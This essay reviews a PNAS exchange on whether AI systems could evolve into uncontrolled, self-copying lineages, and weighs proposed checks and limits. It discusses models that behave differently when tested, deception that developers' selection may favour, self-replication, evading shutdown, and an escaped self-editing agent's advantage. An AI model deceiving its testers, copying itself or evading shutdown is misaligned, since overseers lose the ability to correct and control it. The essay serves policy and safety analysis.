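Breeders can judge an animal only by its appearance and behavior. Müller and colleagues say that people will have to judge increasingly complex AI systems the same way, and that such tests are poor at revealing rare but catastrophic failures. They also describe a trade-off between making a system useful and keeping it controllable.

Rare failures are hard to catch in testing, partly because developers test a system on far fewer tasks than customers use it for. Suppose a system does something disastrous once in every million tasks. A developer who tests it on 10,000 tasks has a 99% chance of seeing no disaster. If customers then use it for 100 million tasks, they can expect about 100 disasters.

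Replying to their answer, Boudry agrees that this is a risk but says it has always been part of domestication, because breeders worked for thousands of years without understanding genetics. But a developer can deploy the same flawed model worldwide within a day, much faster than a medieval breeder's mistake could spread beyond a few fields or kennels.

A system may also behave differently when it detects that people are testing it. Hendrycks compares this to Volkswagen's cars, whose software reduced emissions during official tests and let the cars pollute more on the road. According to *Evolving AI*, the PNAS paper recommends running evolving systems in isolation and releasing the results only after enough testing. The commentary raises the possibility that a system prone to deception might trick its users into thinking it was safe.

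Boudry thinks talk of deception is misleading here. A moth whose wings look like something else doesn't intend to fool anyone, but its genes spread if it does. He argues that a language model's deceptions while in use, by contrast, don't affect how many copies of it will exist. He adds that a single AI product may consist of dozens of models that start up for a short task and then disappear, leaving no lasting individual that could benefit.

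This is a fair point about a chatbot whose answers never affect what its maker does next, but it doesn't apply when developers compare several versions and build on the one that impresses them most. A version that fools them gains descendants, much as the moth does, which is how deception spreads in Harris's model. A person who acts on a false answer can also be harmed even if the system had nothing to gain.

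Boudry also argues that feedback from developers works in people's favour, because AI companies respond to deceptive behaviour by retraining their models. Retraining selects against the deception that companies detect. It may also favour deception they can't detect, depending on how good their tests are, but neither side presents evidence that would settle whether it does.

### How near uncontrolled copying is

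Tests have shown that current models are able to copy themselves, which Müller and colleagues cite in their reply as a reason for urgency.

The ecosystem scenario requires more than the ability to copy. The copies would also have to find computers to run on, avoid being shut down, and keep making copies that differ in ways later copies can inherit. A successful copy in a test is evidence that the first requirement can be met, but little evidence that the others can.

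In their original paper, Müller and colleagues asked whether the world was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment". Boudry objects that the lineage of the virus behind COVID-19 had evolved in wild animals over an immense period, while people have controlled the breeding of AI from the beginning. Müller and colleagues reply that he misread the comparison. They meant that scientists had known all conceivable routes by which new diseases could pass from animals to humans, and that stricter regulation could have limited them.

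Boudry doubts that anyone had identified every route to a pandemic, since many epidemiologists had expected influenza to cause the next one. He thinks it will be equally hard to predict which kinds of feral AI might cause trouble. If so, waiting for a recognisable threat would be risky. That conclusion is closer to the other side's view than to his own.

Müller and colleagues think that the possible collapse of society justifies acting before the evidence is conclusive, and they cite the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration. Boudry says this principle ignores the downsides of giving up a technology. Opposition to nuclear power, for example, led to more deaths from fossil fuel air pollution. He is more open to a narrower rule for risks that are both catastrophic and irreversible.

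The two sides disagree less about what to do than their argument suggests. Boudry finds it plausible that self-copying AI will get loose one day, by accident or through malice, but he expects people to be able to cope with it. He supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. Müller and colleagues go further and call for human control over AI reproduction to be central, absolute and complete, according to the HUN-REN announcement. This seems hard to reconcile with open-weight models, because developers can't control who copies a model after they publish its weights.

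### Five properties of a system that could evolve

Rana and Singh suggest a more practical way to approach the question. They would have regulators ask of any deployed AI whether it could become a lineage, and examine five properties of the system around it:

1. whether it can copy itself or start new instances on its own
2. whether changes to its prompts, memories, tools, code or policies persist and pass to later versions
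3. whether it has a way to produce variation, such as rewriting itself or merging with other models
4. whether anything selects among the variants, such as rewards, benchmarks, market success or the ability to evade controls
5. whether it has access to the wider world through browsers, cloud computing, robots or similar means

They cite Continual Harness as an example of why such checks are becoming urgent. This agent can improve its prompt, skills and memory during one continuous run. The Darwin Gödel Machine is a useful test of the list because the two sides in PNAS disagree about it. Müller and colleagues present it as a step toward the ecosystem scenario, while Boudry sees it as breeding because people chose the benchmarks.

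| Property | Darwin Gödel Machine |
|---|---|
| Copying | Partly present, since a parent writes its child's code but the outer loop chooses the parent and runs the child |
| Persistence of changes | Present, since each child inherits its parent's prompts, tools and workflow |
| Variation | Present, since agents rewrite their own code |
| Selection | Present, since scores on benchmarks that people chose largely determine which agents become parents |
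| Access to the wider world | Limited, since agents can run commands and edit files only in the environment the researchers provide |

The three properties that are fully present show that the agents evolve, but they haven't gone feral because the other two are not fully present. That could change, even with the same code, if someone gave the agents a cloud account and permission to start new instances. Rana and Singh propose limits aimed at this kind of change. The limits would forbid systems to acquire cloud computing or deploy themselves without supervision. They would also require developers to be able to revoke any variant, keep records of each system's ancestry, and test in advance whether it could still be shut down in unfamiliar conditions.

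Rana and Singh don't say how many of the five properties should trigger controls, and requiring all five would be a mistake. An open-weight model that can't copy itself or reach the internet would lack two of them, yet its descendants can still evolve if developers do the copying.

### What an evolutionary origin adds

An evolutionary search that produces an AI also produces relatives that differ from it, and their differences have proved heritable during the search. Evolution therefore supplies the variation and inheritance that the replication argument depends on.

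Producing an AI by evolutionary search doesn't make it independent of its developers. As long as the search's outer loop selects which agents reproduce, selection doesn't favour agents that escape. An ordinary chatbot with permission to rent servers and run modified copies of itself would be closer to operating independently, even though evolutionary search hadn't produced it.

But if an agent from the Darwin Gödel Machine did get out, its inherited ability to edit its own code would give it an advantage over most escaped software.
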